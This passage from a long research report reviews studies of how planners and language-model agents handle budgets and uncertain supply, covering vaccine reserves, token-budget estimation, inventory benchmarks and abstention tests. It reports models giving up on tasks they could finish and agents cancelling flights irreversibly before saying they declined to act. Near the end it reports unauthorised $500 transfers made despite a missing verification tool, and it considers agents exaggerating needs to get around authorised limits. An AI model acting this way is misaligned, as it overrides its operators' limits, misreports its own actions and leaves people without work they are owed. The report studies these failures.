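Ben Chaouch and colleagues emphasise that giving half of all doses to new people saves 33% more lives than storing second doses. Almost all of this gain comes from dropping the reserve. A policy that keeps no reserve but still prioritises second doses saves 2,150 more lives than the storage policy. Giving half of all doses to new people saves only 34 more than that, because it distributes doses in almost the same way. Larger shares matter more, and giving every dose to new people saves another 1,704 lives.

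The reserve did little to protect the programme from delivery interruptions, which reduced the number of lives saved by about a quarter under every policy, whether or not it stored doses. The stored doses kept second appointments on schedule, but people waiting for a first dose still had to wait for deliveries to resume. The policy that stored nothing saved almost as many lives with interruptions as the storage policy did without them.

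The reserve was also larger than it needed to be. It held enough for 21 days of second appointments, although no single interruption could last more than 14. Its size also didn't account for the growth in supply. If deliveries start near zero, about 500,000 doses arrive on day 30 and about 850,000 on day 51. Even if all the doses from day 30 were used as first doses, the deliveries on day 51 would normally cover the second doses.

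### How much depends on lasting protection

In the model, people who respond to the first dose become immune after 14 days and stay immune. Ben Chaouch and colleagues call this assumption a critical limitation. If every dose went to new people, someone vaccinated in December would still be waiting for a second dose in August. The figure of 10,497 would be too high if protection faded during those seven months.

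The case against the reserve depends much less on this assumption. Suppose a planner has 100 doses that it can either store for 21 days or give to new people now. One vaccine protects 80.2% of people after the first dose and 95.6% after the second. The other protects 52% after the first dose and 92% after the second. In the table, one day of protection means one person protected for one day.

| | Moderna-like vaccine | Pfizer-like vaccine |
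|---|---|---|
| Gained by giving 100 doses 21 days earlier | 1,684 | 1,092 |
| Lost if 100 second doses are 14 days late and first-dose protection lasts | 216 | 560 |
| Lost if they are 14 days late and first-dose protection ends on day 21 | 1,338 | 1,288 |

If the first dose's protection lasts, storing the doses is worse even if the planner knows the longest possible interruption is coming. The bottom row shows an extreme case in which the first dose stops working on the day the second is due. Storage is still worse for the Moderna-like vaccine, and it is better for the Pfizer-like vaccine only if the chance of a 14-day delay is above 85%. This calculation is only a rough check because it leaves out the spread of infection and differences in risk between people.

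Other studies have examined how long to delay the second dose, with more varied results. Moghadas, Vilches and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of COVID-19 vaccination strategies with a delayed second dose*, simulated an American population and found that a delay of at least nine weeks prevented more deaths with either vaccine. But if first-dose protection faded, delaying the second Pfizer dose did not clearly reduce infections.

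*Dosing interval strategies for two-dose COVID-19 vaccination in 13 middle-income countries* (Liu, Pearson and colleagues, 2022) examines European countries where supply was much lower. The best policies gave first doses to all older adults, or to all adults, before anyone received a second, which meant waiting more than six months between doses. A four-week interval led to about 10% more deaths. If first-dose protection lasted only two to four months on average, instead of about a year, the best interval was 8 to 20 weeks.

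*Importance of vaccine action and availability and epidemic severity* (Berec, Levínský et al., 2022), a Czech study, used three models to compare intervals of 21 and 42 days between doses. The original 21-day interval prevented more deaths when supply was ample, the epidemic was mild and the vaccine worked mainly by preventing infection or symptoms. The 42-day interval was better when doses were scarce, the epidemic was severe and the vaccine mainly prevented serious illness.

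None of these results supports storing a second dose for everyone. Berec and colleagues set no doses aside even for the 21-day schedule, because new deliveries were arriving fairly regularly. However, the evidence on reserves under random interruptions comes mainly from one model, in which every interruption ends within two weeks. A reserve would be more valuable if a factory could close for three months, because many people would then get their second dose very late. In February 2021, some people in Texas, Washington State and Michigan had to wait for their second dose because planners had given out so many first doses without keeping a reserve.

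### Ignoring new supply and over-insuring against its loss

The ventilator simulation and the vaccine storage policy both undervalued future supply. The simulation fixed the limit at 250, which left out the chance that hospitals would find more ventilators. The storage policy allowed for uncertain deliveries, but covered only the chance that they would stop. It kept doses unused to guard against an interruption longer than any in the model.

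A better forecast would help with both problems, but the right size for a reserve also depends on how much harm a shortage does. A patient who needs a ventilator and does not get one will probably die within hours. Someone whose second dose is two weeks late keeps most of the protection from the first, at least for a while. Under the newsvendor rule, a hospital should therefore hold a much larger reserve than a vaccination programme, even if both face the same chance of an interruption.

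New York City paid about $63,500 per ventilator in advance. If a planner values the use of a ventilator in an emergency at $1 million, it should buy another at that price as long as the chance of needing it is above about 6%. The last few machines in such a reserve will usually stand idle, so NYU Langone's peak use of 58% of its ventilators is not a sign that it had too many.

Reserves can still be too large or arrive too late to help. New York State bought nearly 250,000 items of medical equipment for the pandemic, including ventilators, and a state audit found that it had handed out only three, according to WAMC's *New York spent $452 million on medical equipment to fight COVID* (2025). To judge whether the state was wrong to order the equipment, an auditor would need to know what chance of a shortage it expected when it placed each order and whether the equipment could have arrived before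 the peak, as well as how much went unused.

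## How well language-model agents judge what they have left

A language-model agent may not have a count of its remaining resources, and even when it does, it has to estimate how much the rest of its task will use. An agent that underestimates what the task needs continues work it can't finish, while one that underestimates what it has left abandons work it could have finished.

### The budgets an agent runs on

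Most agents have to stay within several budgets. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and providers charge by the token. A model's context window limits the total number of tokens it can read and write at one time. The operator may also cap the tool calls, such as web searches, or the money and time spent on a task.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 get a message after each tool call with the number of tokens used and left, according to Anthropic's documentation page *Context windows*. No other Claude model receives these messages. For most newer ones, an operator can set a budget for a task, and the model sees a countdown as it works. Anthropic's *Task budgets* calls this budget a "soft hint" because the model may overrun it to finish an action. A separate hard limit cuts off any single response that grows too long.

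The countdown can understate how many tokens are billed. In the documentation's example, an agent with a budget of 100,000 tokens checks a program for security problems in three requests. It generates 15,000 tokens and reads 4,000 tokens of tool results, so the countdown ends at about 81,000. But each request resends the whole conversation, so the bill covers about 20,800 input tokens in addition to the 15,000 generated.

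Repeated input also makes it hard to predict how many tokens an agent will need. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) shows how text that an agent reads early adds to the input of every later call. If an agent opens a 5,000-token file with 20 calls to go, that file adds 100,000 tokens of input. The paper also cites a finding that one run of a task can use 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

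### Replaying finished runs

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents partway through a task can forecast how much more they will need to finish it. An agent first does the task with no cap on usage. The researchers then replay the record to the same model, pausing after each turn except the last to tell it a cap and its usage so far, and to ask whether it can still finish within the cap. The model answers with a range for what it still needs, or with the word "impossible". The run is already over, so these answers can't affect it, and the researchers can measure estimation separately from skill at the task.

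The test has four environments. Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and cannot pull them back, with a cap of 2,500 tokens. In Search-R1, the agent answers questions that can take several searches, with a cap of 3,500 tokens. In SWE-bench, the agent fixes bugs from real reports. In Warehouse, which Lin and colleagues built from a distributor's sales records, the agent runs a business under caps on spending, time and storage space. The five models were GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B. They ran with little or no reasoning, so higher reasoning settings might give better estimates.

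On runs that succeed, a range from L to H earns

1 − (H − L)/R

if it contains the true need R, and nothing if it misses. Scores below zero count as zero. Suppose the agent really needs 1,000 more tokens.

| Answer | Contains 1,000? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 900 to 1,100 | yes | 0.8 |
| 500 to 1,400 | yes | 0.1 |
| 400 to 1,600 | yes | 0 |
| 600 to 950 | no | 0 |
| "Impossible" | – | 0 |

This formula can reward answers that usually miss. If the need is equally likely to be 500, 1,000 or 2,000 tokens, the best answer is any one of those numbers, which is right a third of the time and scores 0.33 on average, while a range covering all three scores 0.08. A low hit rate is therefore weaker evidence of poor judgement than it would be if the models had to give, say, 90% intervals.

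### Low estimates and late alarms

The table shows how often each model's range contained the true need on successful runs.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30% | 23% | 46% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22% | 37% | 45% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44% | 21% | 36% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23% | 21% | 9% | 50% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7% | 0% | 11% | 17% |

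The scoring rule can explain why the ranges were narrow, but it doesn't explain why estimates were more often too low than too high. Lin and colleagues found this bias in all twenty pairs of model and environment, at every stage of the runs. The models were given the cap and their past usage, so the error was in their estimates of how much work remained.

Models that were better at a task were not much better at estimating the resources it would take (the correlation was only about 0.35). On SWE-bench, Opus fixed the most bugs (72%), but GPT-5.2, which fixed 58%, gave the most accurate ranges. Estimates did not always improve as a run went on. Gemini became much better at predicting which Sokoban runs would succeed, while Qwen became worse at predicting success on SWE-bench. In Warehouse, the models usually estimated storage space more accurately than a simple projection of past use, but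 they often did no better than the projection when estimating spending.

On runs that eventually failed, the models still predicted success more than 70% of the time after 60% of the budget was spent. That rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run.

Although the warnings came late, ending each run at the first "impossible" would have saved between 28% (Opus) and 64% (GPT-5.2) of the tokens used on failed runs. It would also have lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. The savings were near zero for most models on Search-R1, where runs are short. Most false alarms came from Warehouse, including 176 of GPT-5.2's 183 and all 50 of Opus's, and none came from SWE-bench.

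These savings exclude the tokens used by the questions themselves. Asking each question means sending the history again and generating a separate answer, which could use up much of the savings on a 2,500-token puzzle. On a long coding task, the questions would add relatively little to the total, especially if the operator asked every ten turns instead of every turn.

### What training changed

Lin and colleagues also trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to estimate its need on an easier version of Sokoban. Its judgments of whether a run could finish were correct in 25.5% of cases before training and about 90% after training on examples with the right answers. The ranges it gave for its need improved less, containing the true value 10.5% of the time before training and 47% after a second stage of training, which used reinforcement learning. After that stage, the middle of the range was still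 typically off by 28%.

The 47% figure reflects the chosen width of the ranges as well as the model's limited skill. Training on ranges that extended 1,000 tokens either side of the true need raised coverage to between 89% and 97%, but the midpoint was then typically off by 170% or more. In other environments, the same small model reached 57% on Search-R1 and 79% for Warehouse spending, but 0% on SWE-bench. Models trained on one kind of puzzle or question kept only 17% to 36% of their score on another. An operator who wants good estimates for a new kind of task will therefore probably need records from that task.

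Ouyang and colleagues used such records to train a separate forecasting program rather than the agent itself. They also measured calibration more directly, by checking how often 90% intervals contained the actual token use. On 48 tasks that they ran repeatedly, the intervals that agents gave at the start contained the actual use 52.7% of the time, compared with 82.0% for the program's intervals.

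The program's main advantage came later in the run. On SWE-bench with GPT-5.4, its average error at the start was 144,000 tokens, close to the agent's 152,000. Once calls were complete and both could revise their forecasts, the program's error was 80,000 tokens and the agent's was 126,000. The program added about 33 milliseconds of computing per run and made no extra model calls. An operator with a few hundred past runs could reasonably let a program like this update the estimate and have the agent decide how to act on it.

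### Giving up with tokens to spare

Some models stop because they wrongly expect to run out of room. Igbinedion, Ross and colleagues (2026) study this in *Lost in Context*, where "context anxiety" means statements in a model's reasoning that the answer would be too long to write out. They gave six models the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a stack of disks must be moved between pegs one disk at a time. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so the length of a correct answer is known in advance.

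Afterwards, the researchers asked each model how many tokens its written answer had taken, excluding the reasoning. The estimates were about 24% too high when the reasoning contained worries about length, and 19% too low otherwise. Responses with such worries were also 15 percentage points less likely to be correct, after adjusting for the model and the number of disks. The share of failures in which the model gave up because of length ranged from 5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 73% for Claude Sonnet 3.7, and was 11% for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5.

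Igbinedion and colleagues argue that overestimating the length leads models to give up. This is hard to establish because the models were asked about the length of a finished answer, and they may not have made the same mistake before starting. Some of their worries about length were also justified. By the paper's figures, a Claude model needs about 25 tokens per move, so the 4,095 moves for 12 disks would take about 102,000 tokens, more than the two Claude models' limit of 64,000. Compared with human readers, the automatic detector wrongly flagged 21% of responses without such worries and missed 20% of those with them.

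The study's training experiment gives better evidence that some models give up too soon. The researchers trained GPT-OSS-20B on puzzles with even numbers of disks, using correct reasoning that expressed no concern about length. On five-disk puzzles, which it had not trained on, the share of responses expressing this concern fell from 28% to 12%, and accuracy rose from 77% to 83%. On seven-disk puzzles, the share fell from 63% to 34%, but the model solved only two of 30 puzzles, up from one. Its predictions of failure on the seven-disk puzzles had mostly been correct, even if the reason it gave was wrong.

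Nolan (2025), in *‘I think you’re testing me’*, reported that the AI company Cognition found Claude Sonnet 4.5 taking shortcuts and leaving tasks unfinished as it neared what it took to be the end of its context window. The model consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. To fix this, Cognition switched on a mode with a million-token window but capped actual use at 200,000. The model then behaved normally, which suggests that it was responding to the limit it expected. The risk of this fix is that an agent planning for a million tokens may leave too much for later and be cut off at 200,000.

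### Whether the findings conflict

The studies measured different things.

| Source | What the model judged | When | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | What it still needed | During the task | Too low |
| Igbinedion and colleagues, worried responses | Length of its written answer | Afterwards | 24% too high |
| Igbinedion and colleagues, other responses | Length of its written answer | Afterwards | 19% too low |
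| Cognition, in Nolan | Context it had left | During the task | Too low |

Underestimating need and underestimating supply have opposite effects. Suppose an agent has 1,000 tokens left. If its task needs 1,200 and it underestimates by 19%, it expects to use 972, carries on and runs out. If the task needs 850 and it overestimates by 24%, it expects to use 1,054 and gives up. It would also give up if it judged the need correctly but believed it had only 800 tokens left.

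The results can therefore all be true. Models may usually be optimistic about their need and still give up on some tasks where a correct answer is obviously long. The results also come from different models. Sonnet 4.5, the subject of Cognition's report, is no longer available on Anthropic's own platforms. To find out whether one model makes both mistakes, researchers would have to ask it to estimate its need and its supply before and during the same tasks, including some with long answers, which none of the three studies did.

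An operator can't correct these errors with a single adjustment. Adding 20% to every estimate of what a task still needs would help an agent that carries on too long, but would make one that already overestimates give up even sooner.

### Showing agents their remaining budget

A simple remedy for an agent that misjudges its remaining resources is to tell it what it has left. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on agents that answer questions by searching the web and reading pages. After every tool response, a "Budget Tracker" showed the agent how many calls it had used and how many remained. With a limit of 100 calls for each tool, the tracker raised accuracy on the BrowseComp question set from 12.6% to 14.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 12.2% to 14.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. These gains are small, and the figures are averages of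 only three runs.

The tracker made a larger difference to cost. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the results were as follows.

| Limit per tool | Tracker | Accuracy | Searches per question | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | no | 10.3% | 7.9 | 5.2¢ |
| 100 | no | 12.6% | 14.2 | 9.9¢ |
| 10 | yes | 12.8% | 8.5 | 6.8¢ |

With the tracker and a limit of 10, the agent matched the accuracy of the plain agent with a limit of 100 and cost 31% less. It spent more than a plain agent with the same limit of 10, but was more accurate. Without the tracker, agents often stopped early with most of their calls left. But the tracker begins with brief advice on how to use tools at different budget levels, so Liu and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the numbers.

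An agent that knows its budget may still make the same choice when the budget changes. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) gives agents 304 tasks in which each action uses part of a budget. A search of local documents uses 18 units, a web search 70, a "deep research" tool 260 and a call to a human 520. In 115 of the tasks, the agent can find the answer only through deep research, which brings the total to about 322 units. A budget of 202 is too small for this, but 370 or 644 is enough.

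GPT-5.4 used deep research in none of the 115 tasks at the lowest budget, one at the middle budget and three at the highest. In another 72 tasks, where a cheap search was enough, Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite mistake, using deep research in 1.4% of tasks at the lowest budget and 19.4% at the highest. Wu and colleagues conclude that the agent's rule for choosing actions has to include the budget, and that stating the budget is not enough.

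GPT-5.4's result may reflect its general use of tools as much as its handling of budgets. In the 115 tasks, it made no tool calls in 64% to 79% of attempts, so it rarely reached the point where the budget should have mattered. The two studies also required different changes in behaviour. An agent with a tracker could improve by making a few more searches of the same kind, whereas GPT-5.4 had to recognise that its evidence was inadequate and buy a much more expensive tool.

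### Results from newer models

Newer models still have trouble dividing a budget they can see. *R³-Bench* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) gave models six problems at a time with one shared allowance, equal to 20% or 80% of what each model would normally use. The main comparison covered six models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. When the models used tools, they could see how many actions they had left. Only DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 50% on a measure of how often models changed strategy in response to new evidence and the remaining budget.

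Under the tighter allowance, models most often missed problems they could have solved because they had spent the budget on others. Under the looser one, they more often stopped partway. Wang and colleagues used separate attempts at each problem to estimate the best division of each model's budget, and this division did better than the model's own in 71 of 72 comparisons. That comparison was unfair to the models because the best division relied on results they could not have known when they chose. Simple fixed schedules are a fairer comparison because a real agent could follow them. In a smaller test with three models and the tighter allowance, at least one such schedule beat the model's own choices in six of nine cases, but no schedule was best for every kind of problem.

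Training can make agents respond to budgets more reliably. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) trains agents with rewards for succeeding within a stated budget. After training on six budget sizes, these agents also did better with sizes they had not seen, while agents trained only for task success still complied poorly. The budget-trained agents generally used more tokens and steps when given a larger budget, but how often they called outside software depended much more on how hard the task was.

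None of these tests covers Claude Opus 5.5 or Claude Fable 5.2, so they may understate what current agents can do.

### Forecasting a change in the cap

All these tests keep the cap fixed during a run. They measure how well an agent judges its needs or uses its allowance, so they mostly concern uncertain consumption rather than uncertain supply. Methods for managing agents' budgets often assume a fixed cap too. The method in *Spend Less, Reason Better* (Li, Deng and colleagues, 2026), for example, subtracts what each action uses from the remaining budget and has no term for new supply. EcoAgent-Bench changes the budget between runs, but the agent never has to predict the change.

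Warehouse comes closest to testing a forecast of supply. Customers pay about 30 days after they receive goods, and factories take 25 to 45 days to make them, so the agent has to anticipate payments that have not yet arrived to judge whether it will reach its cash target. But the caps on spending, time and storage stay the same, and nobody asks the agent how likely they are to rise.

In practice, caps change. Anthropic lets operators set a new task budget partway through a task, and a follow-up message as short as "Continue" can start a fresh one. The countdown shows only the current budget, so an agent that relies on it, like a scheduler working from a snapshot of its machines, may plan with information that goes out of date.

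The word "impossible" in BAGEN also covers two situations that call for different responses if the cap might be raised. A puzzle may have no solution from its current position, so more tokens won't help. Or the agent may need 700 tokens and have only 400, in which case it should consider pausing or asking for more. A more useful answer would give the number of tokens needed, even when it exceeds the cap, and the chance that the task can succeed at all.

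The agent could then combine that chance with a forecast of supply. In the twelve-job example, a held job costs 15, is worth 100 if it finishes, and gets a unit with probability 0.6. Suppose a job that gets a unit finishes with probability q, and a failed attempt costs nothing extra. Holding the job is then worth 60q − 15 on average, so the planner should hold it if q is above 0.25. An agent that estimates q at 0.9 when it is really 0.2 holds the job and loses 3 on average, while an agent that makes the reverse error cancels the job and gives up an average gain of 39. With these numbers, the optimism that Lin and colleagues found would do much less damage than giving up too soon.

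## How language-model agents act when supply changes

BAGEN and the other tests of agents' estimates kept each budget fixed while the agent worked. When supply changes partway through a task, the agent also has to notice the change, make a new plan and decide whether to delay any steps.

### New prices and missing tools

*CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) tests whether agents can find the cheapest way to plan a trip when conditions change along the way. Each task takes several steps, such as searching for hotels and filtering the results. The agent can pay for one tool per step, or for a combined tool that covers several steps at a slightly higher or lower price. The researchers interrupt the task in one of four ways. They tell the agent if they ban a tool or change the traveller's preferences, but not if they change all the prices or remove some combined tools.

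The main score is the share of tasks in which the agent uses exactly the cheapest sequence of tools. On five-step tasks without interruptions, GPT-5 scored 95.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 83.7%. A price change lowered GPT-5's score by about 20 percentage points and Gemini's by almost 40. In the hardest version, GPT-5 scored 34.9%, compared with 74.8% on the longest tasks without interruptions. Banning a tool lowered both models' scores by about 5 to 10 points. A change in preferences also lowered every model's score, while removing combined tools had mixed effects, perhaps because it left fewer sequences to compare.

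A ban changed the best sequence more than new prices did, but new prices hurt the agents' performance more. Qian and colleagues suggest that this is because agents must notice the new prices before they can replan. They did not test the same change with and without an announcement, so other explanations are possible. In *When Successful Strategies Fail*, Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in agents that use a command line. These agents often saw evidence that their tools or files had changed, but failed to work out the cause and revise their plan.

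The CostBench scores probably exaggerate the practical loss, since a plan that costs slightly more than the cheapest counts as a failure. GPT-4o completed 90% of the uninterrupted tasks correctly but used the cheapest sequence in only 14%. The test also gives the agent no price forecast and no option to wait for prices to fall, so it measures only how well agents replan after a change.

### Uncertain demand and delivery times

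An agent that orders stock has to commit before it knows what will arrive or when. Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *AIM-Bench*, gave five models several ordering problems, including the newsvendor problem. Most models ordered too close to average demand, a bias called anchoring. The researchers measured it with a factor α, where

order = average demand + (1 − α) × (best order − average demand).

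An α of 0 means the model places the best order, and an α of 1 means it orders average demand. Suppose average demand is 100 and the best order is 140. GPT-4.1, with an α of about 0.4, would order 124. With an α of 1 in one version of the prompt, GPT-4o would order 100, while DeepSeek-V3, with an α of 1.375, would order 85. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite showed no anchoring. A prompt that told Qwen2.5-72B to reflect first reduced its α from 0.7 to about 0.25.

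In a longer problem, both demand and lead times were random.

| Model | Average stock, in periods of demand | Share of periods out of stock | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 2.4 | 25% | 332 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 4.1 | 29% | 542 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.8 | 26% | 649 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1.7 | 54% | 794 |
| GPT-4o | 4.6 | 46% | 1,090 |

Qwen held almost three times as much stock as GPT-4.1 and still ran out about as often, which suggests that its orders were badly timed as well as too large. Zhao and colleagues conclude that models handle uncertain timing less well than uncertain amounts. But timing and amounts were both random in this problem, so their effects cannot be separated in these results.

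The models also ran companies in a supply chain. All of them produced the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause larger and larger swings in orders further up the chain. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the best at the newsvendor problem, produced the largest swings. Sharing information between the companies reduced Qwen's swings by more than half.

### A fire at the supplier

*MANGO Arena* (Amar, 2026) adds a sudden loss of supply to a similar chain. Language-model agents run a retailer, a distributor, a factory and a supplier for 12 periods, and orders normally take three periods to arrive. In half the games, a fire in period 5 destroys the supplier's stock and stops its production until the end of period 7.

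Amar compared the agents with two scripted policies. Under "pass-through", each company orders what its own customer just ordered. Under "base-stock", each company forecasts demand and orders enough to bring its stock, including goods on the way, up to a target. The table shows the variance of the factory's orders divided by the variance of customer demand.

| Who places the orders | No fire | Fire |
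|---|---|---|
| Pass-through | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Base-stock | 33.2 | 101.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 65.1 | 154.3 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 10.7 | 54.4 |
| GPT-6 Luna, first run | 63.6 | 59.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, second run | 17.1 | 99.4 |

The pilot covered only three small models and three sequences of customer demand. In Luna's second run, the fire seems to make the factory's orders about six times as variable, but in the first it makes almost no difference. Some calls to Luna failed in the first run's games without a fire. No calls failed in either run's games with a fire, yet in one of those games the factory's figure went from 6.9 in the first run to 113.4 in the second, with identical customer demand. Small differences in early orders grow as they move up the chain, so three games are too few to measure how a model responds to a fire.

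Technical failures also distorted the results at first. The software treated a failed call as an order of zero, so 22 of DeepSeek's 288 decisions in its first run looked like choices to order nothing.

In both runs, DeepSeek and Luna made orders more variable than pass-through did at every stage of the chain. Pass-through met all customer demand during the fire, so the chain already had enough stock to get through it. The pilot therefore can't show how agents respond to a shortage that reaches customers.

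### Recognising a shortage and responding to it

A larger test suggests that agents can recognise a shortage and still respond badly. *STOCKTAKE* (Deb and Krishnan, 2026) had four models manage an importer's stock for 26 simulated weeks, with 50 runs each. The agent sees only symptoms of port congestion or a supplier's troubles, such as longer waits for a berth. Each week it states what it thinks is happening and then places an order.

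All four models identified 84% to 88% of the hidden problems, usually within a week, but their costs varied widely. Deb and Krishnan scored them on a scale where 0 is a simple rule that ignores all symptoms and 1 is a program that updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule and simulates possible futures. The models scored between −0.23 and 0.62, and the two that did worse than the simple rule identified problems slightly faster than the other two. The program had the advantage of using the true probabilities, while the models had only a description in words.

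In this simulation, it is a serious mistake to stop ordering until port congestion clears. Sea freight takes three weeks, so goods ordered during the congestion arrive as it clears. An agent that stops ordering is applying the port's current limit to goods that will arrive when the limit is different.

In *How LLM Ordering Agents Respond to Imperfect Typhoon Warnings*, Joo, Cheon and Lee (2026) warn agents on day 11 that a typhoon has a 0.5 chance of closing a port for three days from day 17. On day 15, an update raises the probability to 0.7 or lowers it to 0.3. Orders take four days to arrive, so the importer can build up stock only on days 11 and 12. The update comes too late to build up stock, but an agent can use it to stop ordering extra. Demand averages 4 units a day, so the expected shortfall is 0.5 × 3 × 4 = 6 units.

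Scripted policies saved a little money when the importer added a small buffer. The language models ordered up to about four times as many extra units as a policy whose buffer matched the expected shortfall. Most of them also built up stock at companies further down the chain, which do not receive goods directly from the port. The warning raised average costs for all four models, significantly for two, and did not measurably lower costs even when the port closed. The agents' results cover only ten sequences of customer demand.

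Agents without such a warning may prepare too little. In *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026), agents managed a company's finances for 132 simulated months, with conditions worsening around months 40 to 60. The human baseline built up more than $150 million in cash beforehand, while most agents stayed near their initial $15 million and many failed when conditions changed. An operator therefore can't correct agents by always telling them to hold more or always telling them to hold less.

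### Dividing the work between a model and a solver

If models are better at recognising problems than at choosing quantities, a conventional algorithm could calculate them instead. *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of dividing the work on 1,320 ordering problems. A score of 1 would mean meeting all demand without ever holding leftover stock. The table shows the results for Gemini 3 Flash.

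| Division of labour | All problems | Fixed lead times, synthetic demand | Fixed lead times, real demand | Random lead times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 0.445 | 0.677 | 0.486 | 0.154 |
| Model alone | 0.494 | 0.630 | 0.488 | 0.353 |
| Algorithm advises, model decides | 0.538 | 0.689 | 0.525 | 0.385 |
| Model forecasts, algorithm decides | 0.501 | 0.709 | 0.537 | 0.218 |

Overall, the best arrangement was for the algorithm to advise and the model to decide. With fixed lead times, it worked better for the model to forecast demand and the algorithm to place the order. Advising did better overall because of the problems with random lead times, where an order arrives after one, two or three periods or never, each with equal probability. The algorithm cannot detect a lost order, so it keeps counting those goods as on their way and orders too little, whereas the model can infer that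 they are not coming.

A better algorithm could also detect lost orders. If an order has not arrived after one period, the chance that it is lost rises from 1/4 to 1/3. After two periods it is 1/2, and after three the order is certainly lost. An algorithm that learned these lead times and updated its belief, like the planner with the uncertain delivery, might not need the model to overrule it. The comparison shows that the system has to detect lost orders, but not whether the model should make the final decision.

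Models also adjusted too little when costs changed. Baek and colleagues varied the cost of a shortage relative to that of leftover stock, which moved the ideal chance of having enough stock from 50% to 95%. The algorithm alone had stock left over in 47% of periods at the lower setting and 60% at the higher one, compared with 74% and 76% for the model alone. A planner deciding whether to wait has to weigh the same kinds of cost, so this result is a reason to leave the calculation to an algorithm.

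*Ask, Clarify, Optimize* (Duan, Hu and Jiang, 2026) fully separates collecting information from calculating what to order. One language model questions the user and fills in a table of costs, lead times and other facts, marking each as "undefined" until it has an answer. A solver then computes the ordering policy, and another model explains it. The resulting policies cost 32.1% less than having GPT-4o make the decisions itself. Giving GPT-4o the correct facts did not significantly improve its results, which suggests that calculation was a bigger problem for it than collecting information. A newer model might do better.

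### Acting first and checking afterwards

An agent can do more damage by taking an irreversible step too soon than by wasting money on excess orders. *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task but refuse or ask on the other, which contains a single change such as a missing detail or conflicting evidence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs.

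In 115 runs, or 2.6% of those where the agent should have refused, it acted and then said that it was declining to act. The rate was about 10% for GPT-5.1 on tasks that changed something. In one task, seven models cancelled a flight, which was irreversible, before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. They could have checked the instructions first at no risk.

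Agents were no more careful when an action would change something than when the task was only to provide information. When the problem appeared during the task, 74% of failures came after the agent had seen the evidence in a tool's output, so showing an agent the right information is not enough to make it stop.

The benchmark tests whether agents refuse or ask when they should. A correct refusal ends the task, so the benchmark doesn't test whether an agent would hold a job open, check again later and act once supply arrived. Asking also carries no penalty, whereas a planner that waits incurs a holding cost.

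*Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) trains agents to choose between acting, gathering evidence, asking the user and handing over to a person. The method copies the simulated environment at each decision, tries each permitted choice for one turn and continues each copy to see what follows. Average results improved for three sizes of Qwen3 model, but the evidence was less conclusive when the researchers resampled whole families of tasks.

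### Waiting for a larger reward

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapts the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one treat now or wait and receive two. At each of 20 steps, an agent can claim 1 point and stop, or keep waiting for a guaranteed 2 points at the end. Across eight models, agents waited to the end in 82.4% of 84,540 runs.

Some models tended to claim the point early and others late, while a few almost always waited. At any given step, the odds of claiming the point were 8.65 times as high for an agent told to act as a child as for one told to act as an adult. The overall figure therefore depends partly on how many of these deliberately difficult instructions the researchers included.

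The experiment tests whether an agent can keep to a decision over many steps, which matters when lead times are long. However, waiting carries no penalty and the reward is certain, so an agent that never gives up gets a perfect score. The same agent would do badly with the delivery that might not exist, because it would never stop paying to hold the jobs. To test whether agents know when to stop waiting, researchers would need to penalize each step and make the reward uncertain. The study also used mostly small, older models, such as GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

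### Physical limits and authorised limits

A service with only ten working machines has a physical limit. A project that may use only ten of a hundred machines has an authorised limit, because the people in charge could raise it at once but have chosen not to. *LazyAgent* (Heng, 2026), a company's paper on software for running agents' plans, makes the related point that a step can be ready to run and necessary for the task without anybody having authorised it.

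A planner can assign a probability to a change in either limit, but the limits differ in what it should do to bring the change about. In the twelve-job example, the planner should pay up to 40 for express shipping that raises the chance of a delivery. If it reasoned the same way about an authorised limit, it could decide to exaggerate its needs or get around the limit. Some agents already bypass controls, as in tests by Liu and colleagues where GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that a required verification tool was missing. A planner may therefore consider the chance of a higher cap when deciding whether to hold a job, but it should seek one only by asking openly, and it should keep to the current cap until it gets an answer.

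### Putting irreversible steps behind a check

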